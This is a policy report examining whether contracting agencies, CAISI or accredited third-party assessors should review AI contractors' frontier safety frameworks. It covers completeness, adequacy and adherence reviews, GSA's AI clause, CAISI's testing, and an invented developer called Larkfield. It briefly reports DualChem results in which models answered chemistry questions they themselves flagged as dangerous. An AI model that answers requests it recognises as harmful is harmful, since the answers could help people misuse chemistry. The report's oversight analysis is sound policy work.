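# Who should review AI contractors' safety frameworks: contracting agencies, CAISI or accredited third parties

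## What does reviewing a contractor's safety framework involve?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out the severe dangers it tests its models for, the capability level at which it will treat a model as dangerous, and the protections it will apply when a model reaches that level. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document a Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a Responsible Scaling Policy. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

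If the US government made a safety framework a condition of its AI contracts, someone would have to judge whether the framework is good enough and whether the company follows it. The agency buying the AI could do this, as could the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing (CAISI) or private assessors who examine developers for a fee. Choosing among them is hard without first deciding what the review involves, since it could mean checking a document against a checklist or spending weeks inside the company.

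### What a framework contains

Stelling and colleagues, of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, divide a good framework into four parts. First, the company identifies the risks, including ones nobody has yet catalogued. Second, it decides how much risk it will accept and picks measurable signs that a model is approaching that limit. Third, it specifies protections, such as security against theft of the model and filters against misuse. Fourth, the company names who makes the decisions and who checks them.

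The core of a safety framework is a conditional promise. Anthropic describes its original policy of September 2023 as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which the company brings in stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain capability level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, rates a model "High" for cyberattack capability if it can automate either whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI promises to have security controls and misuse safeguards that meet a matching "High" standard before it releases such a model, and to have further safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself before using it on a large scale inside the company. A model reaches the next threshold, "Critical", if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical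 systems and build working attacks on them without human help. At that point, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

That clause stopped being hypothetical on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical cyber threshold. A reviewer would immediately have asked whether OpenAI had written the Critical standard by then, on what date, and what work on the model went on before it was written. Nobody can answer these questions from the framework alone.

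### How a contract could require one

Agencies already use contracts to impose security standards on their suppliers, and *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) uses that history as a guide for AI. The Pentagon at first let suppliers vouch for their own cybersecurity. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they lacked many of the controls, including some basic ones. The Pentagon then set up three levels of checking: a self-assessment by the supplier, a government review of the supplier's security plan with an interview, and an on-site check that the supplier had carried out the plan.

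An AI clause could work in a similar way. It would require the company to have a framework with certain elements, follow it while the contract runs, let a reviewer see the evidence, and report any change. The duty to report changes matters because developers revise these documents often. Anthropic issued version 3.1 of its policy in April 2026, which defined one threshold more clearly, and in August OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Stelling and colleagues found revisions that had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. If a contract binds a company to "its framework" without naming a version, the company can change its own obligations by revising the framework.

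No federal rule appears to make a safety framework a condition of a contract, so the question of who should review frameworks concerns a proposed requirement. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues named two jurisdictions with rules that refer to frameworks, the European Union and California. Developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, under which they supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Neither is a federal purchasing rule. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* was still urging policymakers to write audit requirements into procurement. The evidence stops that month, so it cannot exclude a later rule or a term in an individual contract.

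### An invented example

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, sells the same model to three federal agencies: one that pays benefits, one that runs dams and power lines, and one that belongs to the military. Each contract requires Larkfield to have a safety framework and follow it. Larkfield's framework contains this sentence: "We will release a model above our cyber threshold only after we have tested its safeguards." Larkfield sets the threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help.

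The promise looks reasonable. How well it holds up depends on which kind of review Larkfield gets.

### Three depths of review

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes whether a company complies with its framework from whether the framework is adequate to the risk. Checking only that the document has all its required parts is a shallower review than assessing either. The table shows what each depth of review would require.

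| | Completeness review | Adequacy review | Adherence review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the framework contain every element the contract requires? | Would its thresholds, tests and safeguards control the risks it names? | Does the developer do what it wrote? |
| Reading | The framework and the contract's list | The framework, the reasoning behind its thresholds, test designs and results | Procedures, approvals, board minutes, test results, system logs |
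| Interviews | None, or a company contact for unclear passages | The staff who set the thresholds and designed the safeguards | Executives, the people in charge of each process, engineers |
| Access | Public documents | Confidential technical reports, sometimes the model | Internal records and systems |
| Skills | Careful reading, knowledge of the contract | Expertise in the danger itself, in AI testing and in risk analysis | Audit experience, with enough AI knowledge to read the evidence |
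| Verdict | Complete, or a list of gaps | A grade or a reasoned opinion | Compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant, or impossible to determine |

**Completeness.** A reviewer with a checklist would find a threshold, a safeguard step and a condition for release in Larkfield's sentence. If the contract also requires a named decision-maker and Larkfield hasn't named one, the reviewer sends the document back. Larkfield could fail a review at this depth for few other reasons.

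The result of a completeness review depends on how demanding its checklist is. Stelling and colleagues did something close to a very demanding review when they scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They scored whether each commitment was present, not how good it was. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 54%. An agency could pass all twelve frameworks with a ten-item list but would probably pass none if it required everything in the benchmark. The benchmark came from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and some of the frameworks have changed since they were scored.

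**Adequacy.** An adequacy reviewer would object to the word "tested", because Larkfield could keep its promise to test its safeguards and still release the model if they failed. The reviewer could also challenge the threshold, since a model that helps an unskilled criminal break into a poorly defended hospital network falls below it. The reviewer would also ask whether "release" covers use by Larkfield's own staff, because Larkfield's framework, unlike OpenAI's, has no separate rule for large-scale internal use.

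To settle such points, the reviewer needs Larkfield's threat model, a step-by-step account of how its product could lead to serious harm. Stelling and colleagues favour a scheme in which the company states the most risk it will tolerate, chooses one measure of danger and one of safeguard strength, and shows why meeting the safeguard measure keeps the remaining risk under the limit. No company is close to doing this, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, often using vague words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

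If a developer has not said how much risk is too much, a reviewer judging whether its framework is adequate has to decide. That decision involves policy as well as engineering, which affects who should do the review. A private firm may know the engineering better than any official and still have no standing to decide how much danger the public should bear.

Reviewing a safety framework requires judgement, and competent panels might reach different conclusions. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, try to make the review more systematic with seven criteria and 21 indicators, which graders could apply through surveys, audits or Delphi studies (rounds of expert judgement in which panel members see the group's answers and revise their own). Better documentation from developers would also help. In September 2026 OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases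 for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Ideally this documentation would amount to a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. With a safety case, a reviewer could look for the weak step in the developer's argument without first having to reconstruct it.

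**Adherence.** The reviewer takes Larkfield's sentence as it stands and looks for three dates: when tests first put the model above the threshold, when the safeguard tests ended, and when the first agency received the model. Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers, according to how deep inside the company it lies. Organisation charts and board minutes record how the company means to govern itself. Written procedures and approval emails record how it carries this out. Staff interviews and walkthroughs show what people do in practice, and technical sources, such as test results and system logs, allow a check against the systems themselves. Larkfield's minutes may record that an executive approved the release, but the reviewer would need the logs to establish that Larkfield shipped the version it tested.

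The reviewer first has to turn the promise into things that can be checked. Homewood and colleagues describe a method from financial auditing in which the company breaks each commitment into "controls", specific practices that are either in place or not, and the reviewer tests a random sample. For Larkfield, the controls might be a signed test report dated before release and a fresh test after any change to the safeguards. Some promises are hard to check this way. Homewood and colleagues quote a line from Anthropic's 2025 policy under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. Anthropic could hardly break that commitment, so finding it compliant would mean very little.

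Reviewers need both AI expertise and experience of compliance reviews, but Homewood and colleagues rated none of six kinds of firm, from accountants to AI testing specialists, high on both. The company's staff may also withhold information because they fear retaliation or because their pay rises when the product ships. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and judge the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. A finding today that a company follows its framework therefore depends partly on trusting what the company chose to hand over, and it can go out of date within days or weeks as the model changes.

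A worse problem for the agencies buying from Larkfield is that the company could pass an adherence review after releasing a model whose safeguards had failed its own tests. The reviewer would be correct to find that Larkfield kept its promise if it had never promised to withhold such a model. An agency that pays only for adherence review may therefore get a contractor that faithfully follows an inadequate framework. Adequacy review alone has a different risk, because nobody checks whether the contractor does what its framework says.

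### Why a capability evaluation is something else

Much of the AI safety work that governments and outside specialists now do is capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a recent example, DualChem, which Scale AI built with the Commerce Department's testing centre. It consists of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale ran it on roughly 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%.

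Nobody can tell from such a score whether a developer has put its threshold in the right place, or whether an executive has overridden the safety staff. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk arises from how a company's systems, hardware and governance interact, so even a rigorous test of a model is not enough on its own to evaluate all of the company's safety claims.

The reviews still depend on evaluations. Larkfield's promise applies only to a model above the cyber threshold, so someone has to test whether a model is above it. If Larkfield's own test puts the model just below the threshold and an independent test puts it just above, the adherence reviewer has a serious finding. But a body that runs such tests well has only one of the skills a framework review requires.

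### The candidates and the tests

The contracting agency is the federal body that buys the model and administers the contract. It acts through a contracting officer, who has the legal power to award, change and end the contract.

CAISI is the government's centre for AI testing, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Commerce Secretary announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST (2025). By late October 2026 its name had changed again, to the title of NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. This report keeps the older, better-known abbreviation. The tasks NIST lists for the centre on that page include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations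 of dangerous capabilities, but not reviewing frameworks.

A third-party assessor is an organisation that examines a developer's safety practices, usually for a fee, and is part of neither the developer nor the government. An accrediting authority would decide which assessors could do this work by formally recognising them as competent and independent.

The candidates can be compared on five criteria. Authority is the power to demand evidence and attach consequences to a bad verdict. Capacity means having enough people with the right skills for the depth of review the contract requires. Independence depends on what the reviewer stands to gain or lose by the verdict. Confidentiality is the ability to see a developer's secrets without leaking them. The last criterion is how much money and time the review takes. A candidate may do well on some criteria and badly on others, and the results change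 with the depth of review. Any of the three candidates could check Larkfield's framework for missing parts. It is harder to decide who should judge whether the framework is adequate. Three agencies working separately could interpret the word "tested" in three different ways. A single reviewer would give them one interpretation, but all three agencies would then be relying on it even if it was mistaken.

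## Can the agency that buys the AI review the framework itself?

An agency has legal power over its contractor at several points, from the invitation to bid to the end of the contract, and it could review the contractor's safety framework at most of them. How much it would learn depends on what it wrote into the original contract and whether anyone on its staff can judge the contractor's answers.

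### Where a review would fit in the buying process

A purchase begins with a solicitation, in which the agency describes what it wants and how it will choose among the offers. In writing it, the contracting officer and the office that needs the system help determine what a later reviewer will be able to do. They can require bidders to submit their frameworks, specify which version will bind the winner, define terms such as "tested", and secure access to the company's staff and records. If they leave out access, they may not get it later, because the government's standard terms for commercial purchases allow changes only when both sides agree in writing.

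A panel of agency staff then scores the offers. It can use only the factors listed in the solicitation, and a losing bidder can protest if the panel strays from them. The panel could easily do a completeness review as a pass-or-fail test. It could also score adequacy, but it would have only what the bidders chose to submit, and it would need someone who could defend a low score against the bidder's experts.

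Before awarding the contract, the contracting officer has to find that the winning bidder is "responsible", meaning that it has the money, organisation, skills, record and integrity to do the job. The officer can ask specialists to survey the company first. An official is therefore already judging the company as well as its product, but only on whether it can perform this particular contract. Larkfield could run a benefits chatbot well with a poor plan for models that can hack, so its framework would matter little here unless the solicitation had made it a requirement.

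During the contract, the agency accepts or rejects what the contractor delivers. A representative appointed by the contracting officer, often from the office using the system, usually does the technical check. If the contract listed the framework and every revision as deliverables, the representative could reject a revision that dropped a required element.

Under the standard commercial terms, the government's right of inspection covers only the goods and services that the contractor offers for acceptance. An agency could therefore test Larkfield's model, but it would need a separate clause to get the approval emails and system logs that an adherence review depends on.

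The agency's great advantage is that it can act when something has gone wrong. A contracting officer can terminate a contract for cause if the contractor breaks its terms. The officer can also terminate for the government's convenience, so an agency that thinks a framework is inadequate can end the contract without proving a breach, though the government then pays for the work done and some of the costs of stopping. A different official can suspend or debar a company, which shuts it out of new contracts across the government.

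Attaching that penalty to a company's conduct has a recent precedent. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys commercial goods and services for much of the government, described new contract terms under an executive order against racially discriminatory diversity programmes. A contractor that fails to comply with them may face suspension or debarment. A framework clause could carry the same penalties.

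### GSA's AI clause

GSA has already written some of these powers into a standard clause for buying AI. It issued the clause on 28 September 2026, in memo RGO-2026-01, as a "class deviation", an approved departure from its purchasing regulation for a whole category of contracts. GSA can use a deviation immediately and hold the formal rulemaking later. The clause has applied to new GSA solicitations since 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, and contracting officers may add it to older contracts. It covers purchases in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model.

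FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the policy's most important safety provisions. The government may run automated assessments of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". It may also suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with performance issues. The contractor must notify the government within seven calendar days of a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, makes its output materially more biased, or degrades its performance or truthfulness.

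These are strong powers over a product. An agency could test Larkfield's model for hacking ability and, if it disliked the result, stop using the model the same day. But an automated assessment of a model is a capability evaluation, so it doesn't examine the framework. The seven-day notice has a similar gap. Larkfield would have to report loosening the filters on its model, but apparently not rewriting its framework to raise the cyber threshold if it left the current model unchanged.

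The clause has other deadlines that a reviewer could use. According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), a contractor must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model, and must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it. The 30 days would give an agency time to ask whether the new model has crossed a threshold in the developer's framework, but the contract would also have to require someone to answer.

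At present, nobody seems to have to review the framework. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) points out that GSA's clause overrides the contractor's own commercial agreements. GSA could therefore have imposed a framework on reluctant developers. But the accounts of the clause by Will, Mondaq, Legal 500 and MeriTalk mention no duty to have a safety framework, set capability thresholds or open internal safety records.

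Agencies do have some right to vendors' documents, but its purpose is to keep ideological bias out of government AI. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to obtain information from vendors on how they build, train and modify their models, as Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains. GSA's clause keeps part of this policy. According to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, contractors must still supply documentation and testing methods tied to the government's "unbiased AI principles" on request. That doesn't necessarily let an official ask how a company tested its model for help with cyberattacks.

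A framework requirement would also often have to bind a company other than the one selling to the agency. One firm may develop a model, a second host it and a third build it into the service that the agency buys. Under GSA's clause, the main contractor passes obligations down to subcontractors only if they handle government data. The chip maker Nvidia had asked for this over the summer, when its external affairs chief wrote that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That rule makes sense for protecting data, but a safety framework comes from the model's developer, which may never handle the agency's data if another firm hosts the model. The clause also generally excludes AI that a contractor uses only for its own internal work, whereas OpenAI's framework, for example, covers large-scale use inside the company.

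GSA could fix all this fairly quickly, at least on paper. It took the clause from a first public draft in March 2026 to a final version in September without needing Congress to act.

### Whether agencies have the people

It is harder to say whether agencies have anyone who could review the frameworks. A recent count of purchasing staff with AI expertise and an audit of how agencies have handled their AI contracts would help. The closest evidence is the Pentagon's older record with cybersecurity, which isn't encouraging.

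The Pentagon's suppliers had to meet federal rules for protecting sensitive unclassified information by 2017, but the department did not formally set out instruction and annual training for its own staff until 2020, as Schoemaker recounts. In 2019, its inspector general found that officials oversaw contractors inconsistently and had not verified the security of the contractors' networks. In 2023, the inspector general found that staff were still not consistently completing the training. These officials had a written list of security controls to check. A reviewer judging whether Larkfield's framework is adequate would have to decide, without an agreed list, whether its threshold for automated hacking is in the right place.

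Schoemaker judged that putting skilled assessors in every Pentagon office was "not realistic", and that trying to led to ineffective oversight. The Pentagon eventually gave the work to a specialist centre inside the Defense Contract Management Agency, which administers contracts for the military. If the government's largest buyer had to pool its experts in cybersecurity, a much older field, it is hard to see how dozens of smaller agencies could each maintain a team for frontier AI.

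They have also had less practice. Schoemaker puts federal AI awards at $3.3 billion in 2022, under half of one percent of the more than $760 billion the government spends on contracts in a year. The share has presumably grown since. After GSA issued its clause, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, welcomed the power to suspend a model, but told FedScoop he hoped that "sufficient groundwork" had gone into preparing the officials who would apply the clause.

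GSA has sought help with evaluating AI models. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with CAISI to evaluate models for USAi, a platform where agencies can try AI systems from different companies. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, CAISI supplies tools and guidance, and helps GSA choose benchmarks, interpret the results and test models in real federal work. The two also plan guidelines and checklists that other agencies can adopt. A GSA spokesman did not respond when FedScoop asked how GSA evaluates models now, what its rubric would look like and whether it would publish its assessments.

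The partnership makes agency review more plausible than the Pentagon's history suggests, because an agency can rely on a partner's experts when it can't hire its own. For now, though, GSA is getting help with testing models, not with reviewing frameworks.

### Civilian agencies and the Pentagon

The Pentagon would start from a better position than most civilian agencies because it has its assessment centre and an agency for managing contracts. Audits of 117 suppliers, which it reported on in 2022, found hundreds of unmet security requirements, so it evidently has access to people who can identify a contractor's failings. A small agency that pays benefits is unlikely to have anything comparable.

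But a framework condition that GSA wrote for civilian buyers would not automatically apply to military contracts. GSA's clause applies to GSA's own procurements, and since February 2026 military contracting officers have followed DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39* when buying information technology. The budget office's guidance on obtaining information about models also exempts national security systems, which include some of the uses where a dangerous capability could matter most.

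Civilian agencies don't all follow the same rules either. The council overseeing the current overhaul of federal purchasing rules told each agency to issue its own deviations, according to a memorandum from the Department of Commerce (2025). Many of these may adopt the same model text, but a framework requirement could still easily enter different agencies' contracts at different times and in different words.

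### What the three agencies would make of Larkfield

The best argument for letting agencies do the review is that they know what they are buying and why. The agency that runs dams and power lines knows whether Larkfield's model will run on an office network or connect to the systems that open floodgates. The military may order a version with some cyber safeguards switched off so that its specialists can use the model to look for weaknesses. Even if Larkfield kept its promise and tested its safeguards thoroughly on the public version, those tests would be weak evidence about the military's version. An outside reviewer who examined Larkfield's framework in general could miss this.

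The agency can also act on what a review finds. If the dam operator learns that Larkfield's safeguards failed their tests, it can suspend the model that day under terms like GSA's and later end the contract. CAISI or a private assessor could only report the failure. Schoemaker recommends that the government keep the final approval even where private auditors do the checking, and for a contract that decision naturally belongs to the official who can sign or end it.

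However, an agency's knowledge of how it uses a model helps with only part of what a framework is for. Larkfield's cyber threshold is meant to stop criminals from using its model to break into, say, a hospital. That danger is the same whether or not the benefits agency uses the model to draft letters. The agency has no special insight into the danger, and suspending its own use wouldn't stop criminals from using the model. It may still be able to pressure Larkfield by threatening to take its business away, but the threat is weaker if the agency depends on the model to pay people on time.

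The three agencies could also reach different verdicts. Suppose Larkfield's model is above the cyber threshold and its safeguards have failed a test. The benefits agency has no AI specialist, works through a checklist and passes the framework. The dam operator's engineers take "tested" to mean "tested and found to work", and they fail Larkfield for breaking its promise. The military's reviewers read the sentence literally and find that Larkfield has complied. Larkfield can then show new customers that two of the three agencies passed it.

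Agencies could reasonably disagree about whether the safeguards are good enough. The same safeguards may be adequate for drafting letters but not for running a dam, and each agency should be free to decide that for itself. But whether Larkfield tested its safeguards before release is a question of fact, and whether its contract required them to pass is a question of interpretation. The agencies should reach the same answers to both, at least if all three contracts use the same words.

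Three reviews might still catch an error that one would miss, but only if the reviewers are good enough to find it. Three overstretched teams reading the same document against the same checklist would probably overlook the same things. Larkfield would also have to produce its logs and lend out its engineers three times, and the agencies would bear part of the cost. FedRAMP, the federal programme for assessing the security of cloud services, tries to avoid this duplication by letting agencies reuse one assessment.

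GSA could do something similar through its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts that many agencies buy from. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini all joined it in August 2025. GSA could review Larkfield's framework once, when Larkfield applied to join, and leave each agency to decide whether the model suited its own work. Larkfield would face the same interpretation of "tested" from every agency that bought through the schedule, though the military could still buy under its own contracts. But GSA would be judging AI companies for buyers across the government, and it has already asked CAISI for help with the simpler task of testing their models.

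## Is CAISI equipped to review frameworks for the whole government?

CAISI already helps GSA test models, and the leading American developers let it examine their systems before release. It would be the obvious candidate if the government wanted a single body to review safety frameworks. But its budget is about $10 million a year, it lost two directors in 2026, and neither companies nor agencies have to act on its findings.

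### What CAISI is authorised to do

CAISI sits within NIST, which develops measurements and technical standards that companies mostly adopt by choice. Neither is a regulator. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has made the centre industry's main government contact for testing and research on commercial AI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House also told the centre to lead assessments of models' national security risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. These instructions come from the executive branch, which can change them without Congress. FedScoop pointed out in June 2026 that Congress had never formally authorised the centre.

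CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. All the major American frontier developers now take part, but CAISI has no legal power to make them continue.

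Congress often settles questions like this in the annual defence authorisation act, but so far it has not done so for CAISI. The fiscal 2026 act does deal with AI contractors. Ferraro (2026), in *CMMC For AI?*, explains that it directs the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys and add them to CMMC, its cybersecurity certification programme for contractors. Those requirements cover threats to the AI system, such as tampering and data leaks, rather than the harm a model could help someone do.

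Congress has not finished the fiscal 2027 act. The House passed its version in July, and MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes its technology provisions, including a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents. None of the provisions it describes concerns CAISI, though the summary is short and could have omitted one. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the Senate's text was still a committee version in mid-October.

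A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI a basis in statute. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June. Under the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text prepared for that meeting, the centre would evaluate models under voluntary agreements, help NIST develop voluntary standards, and assess whether companies were adopting them. That last duty comes closest to framework review. If NIST published guidance on what a good framework contains, CAISI could report which developers followed it. However, the bill gives the centre's director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", and the provision would expire after five years.

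Even with this statute, CAISI couldn't make Larkfield open its records. An agency could probably solve this through its contract by naming CAISI as its technical adviser, requiring Larkfield to give CAISI access, and leaving the final decision to the contracting officer. CAISI would then rely on the agency's rights under the contract and wouldn't need enforcement powers of its own.

### How CAISI tests a model

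Developers give CAISI access to their models for testing, often before the public can use them. NIST says that developers frequently supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. This lets evaluators measure what a model is able to do, because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of it, and someone may later find a way around the refusal.

The evaluators look for abilities that matter to national security, mainly those involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The agreements let them work in classified settings, where they can use information too sensitive for an ordinary test. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. A weapons specialist in the group might recognise a dangerous answer that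 a computer scientist would miss.

The agreements also provide for sharing information, which NIST says drives "voluntary product improvements" by the developers. CAISI can test a model again after its release.

If Larkfield took part, CAISI could test its model without safeguards to see whether it can break into a well-defended network. It could then test whether the safeguards on the public version prevent the same attacks. If the safeguards failed, CAISI would tell Larkfield, which could still release the model.

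By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. It is hard to tell how good they were. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, compared CAISI with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which does similar work. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released with their recent models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. That's not a good sign, though CAISI's results may have been classified or the companies may have left them out.

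DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale published in October, gives some idea of the centre's public work. Scale and the government agreed to collaborate in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. Earlier benchmarks had focused on openly harmful requests. For DualChem, experts picked realistic questions with an ambiguous purpose, such as how to carry out a synthesis that could yield either a useful or a harmful material, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train their models on them.

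The researchers checked the answers for accuracy and also compared the models' ratings of how dangerous each question was with the experts' ratings. These ratings often differed considerably. Models usually answered even the questions they flagged as potentially dangerous. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, told FedScoop that the team had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

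A framework reviewer could use that result. Suppose a developer's main safeguard against chemical misuse is that its model recognises and refuses dangerous requests. DualChem suggests that many models recognise the danger and answer anyway, so the reviewer should ask for evidence that this model behaves differently. But DualChem is only indirect evidence of what CAISI can do alone, because Scale ran the evaluation and reported the findings. It also came out 20 months after the partnership began, and a contracting officer could not wait that long for a verdict.

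### What this experience prepares it for

CAISI's scientists would be very useful in an adequacy review, though a completeness review would waste their skills. They could judge whether Larkfield's hacking test measures the relevant ability, whether its threshold is too high, and whether its safeguards withstand a determined attacker. They have also tested models from several companies, so they might notice that Larkfield uses a much easier test than its competitors. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre sought public comment in 2026 on draft best practices for automated benchmark tests. Drafting such practices requires expertise close to that needed to criticise a developer's test design.

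CAISI is less prepared for the rest of an adequacy review. Testing a model does not show whether a company's safety committee can stand up to its chief executive. If a developer has not said how much risk it will tolerate, someone with political authority would have to set, or at least approve, a limit before CAISI could judge whether the framework met it.

An adherence review would require audit skills that none of CAISI's described work calls for. CAISI's tests could still catch a model that the developer had wrongly placed below a threshold.

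### Money, staff and leadership

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026. That is about an eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published in November. In July, Transformer reported that the British institute had almost six times CAISI's budget and more than three times its staff. Neither article includes CAISI's headcount. If CAISI spent its whole budget reviewing the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published them by December 2025, it would have roughly $830,000 per company but nothing left for testing models.

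Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led OpenAI's work on aligning models, which means getting them to do what people intend. A few specialists of that calibre could probably judge the technical claims in several frameworks a year, but they couldn't also check every contractor's internal records at each model release.

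H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year and let the centre hire up to 15 experts outside the normal federal rules on appointments and pay. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the money "insufficient" and offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and remove the cap on experts. He withdrew both, saying the right numbers weren't yet clear. A broader draft bill that he is leading with Representative Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. Even if one of these bills passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

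CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and Arvind Raman became acting director, as Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reported. Raman also runs NIST. In November the centre still had no permanent head, and some of its officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. Agencies that relied on CAISI would need it to interpret a framework the same way from one contract to the next, which is harder to promise when its leadership keeps changing.

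The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments. In June, administration officials told it to halt publication while they implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally, and it could presumably review frameworks internally too and send its findings privately to the agencies that needed them. But if every agency relied on CAISI alone, outside experts would have little chance of catching a mistake without seeing its reasoning.

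### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order that prompted the halt, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials.

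The order also calls for a voluntary scheme under which developers can ask whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise a licensing requirement, so a developer can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme could miss dangers if major developers stayed out, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short.

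Several departments help to design the tests, but the NSA's director has the decisive role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch its errors. It suggests giving the assessment to federally funded research centres such as those run by MITRE. The same objection would apply to CAISI if it wrote the government's criteria for safety frameworks and graded every company against them.

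The order does not mention CAISI and only has the departments consult the Commerce Secretary through NIST's director. Hindustan Times reported that some officials were upset because they thought the order had given CAISI's work to a new group. In October, however, CAISI still had a role in the administration's plans for testing models before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

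The order does leave room for a framework reviewer. The NSA could find that Larkfield's model is dangerous without learning whether Larkfield tested its safeguards or who approved the release. Its classified process also covers only cyber capabilities, while frameworks usually also address other dangers, including biological and chemical weapons. CAISI has worked on all of these.

The cyber threshold is secret, though, which could make the job awkward. If the NSA considers a model dangerous at a lower level of hacking ability than Larkfield's framework does, CAISI might have good reason to call Larkfield's threshold inadequate but be unable to explain why to the agency that pays benefits. The contracting officer there would have to reject a bidder, and perhaps defend the decision against a protest, based on evidence the officer had never seen.

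### Would companies still cooperate?

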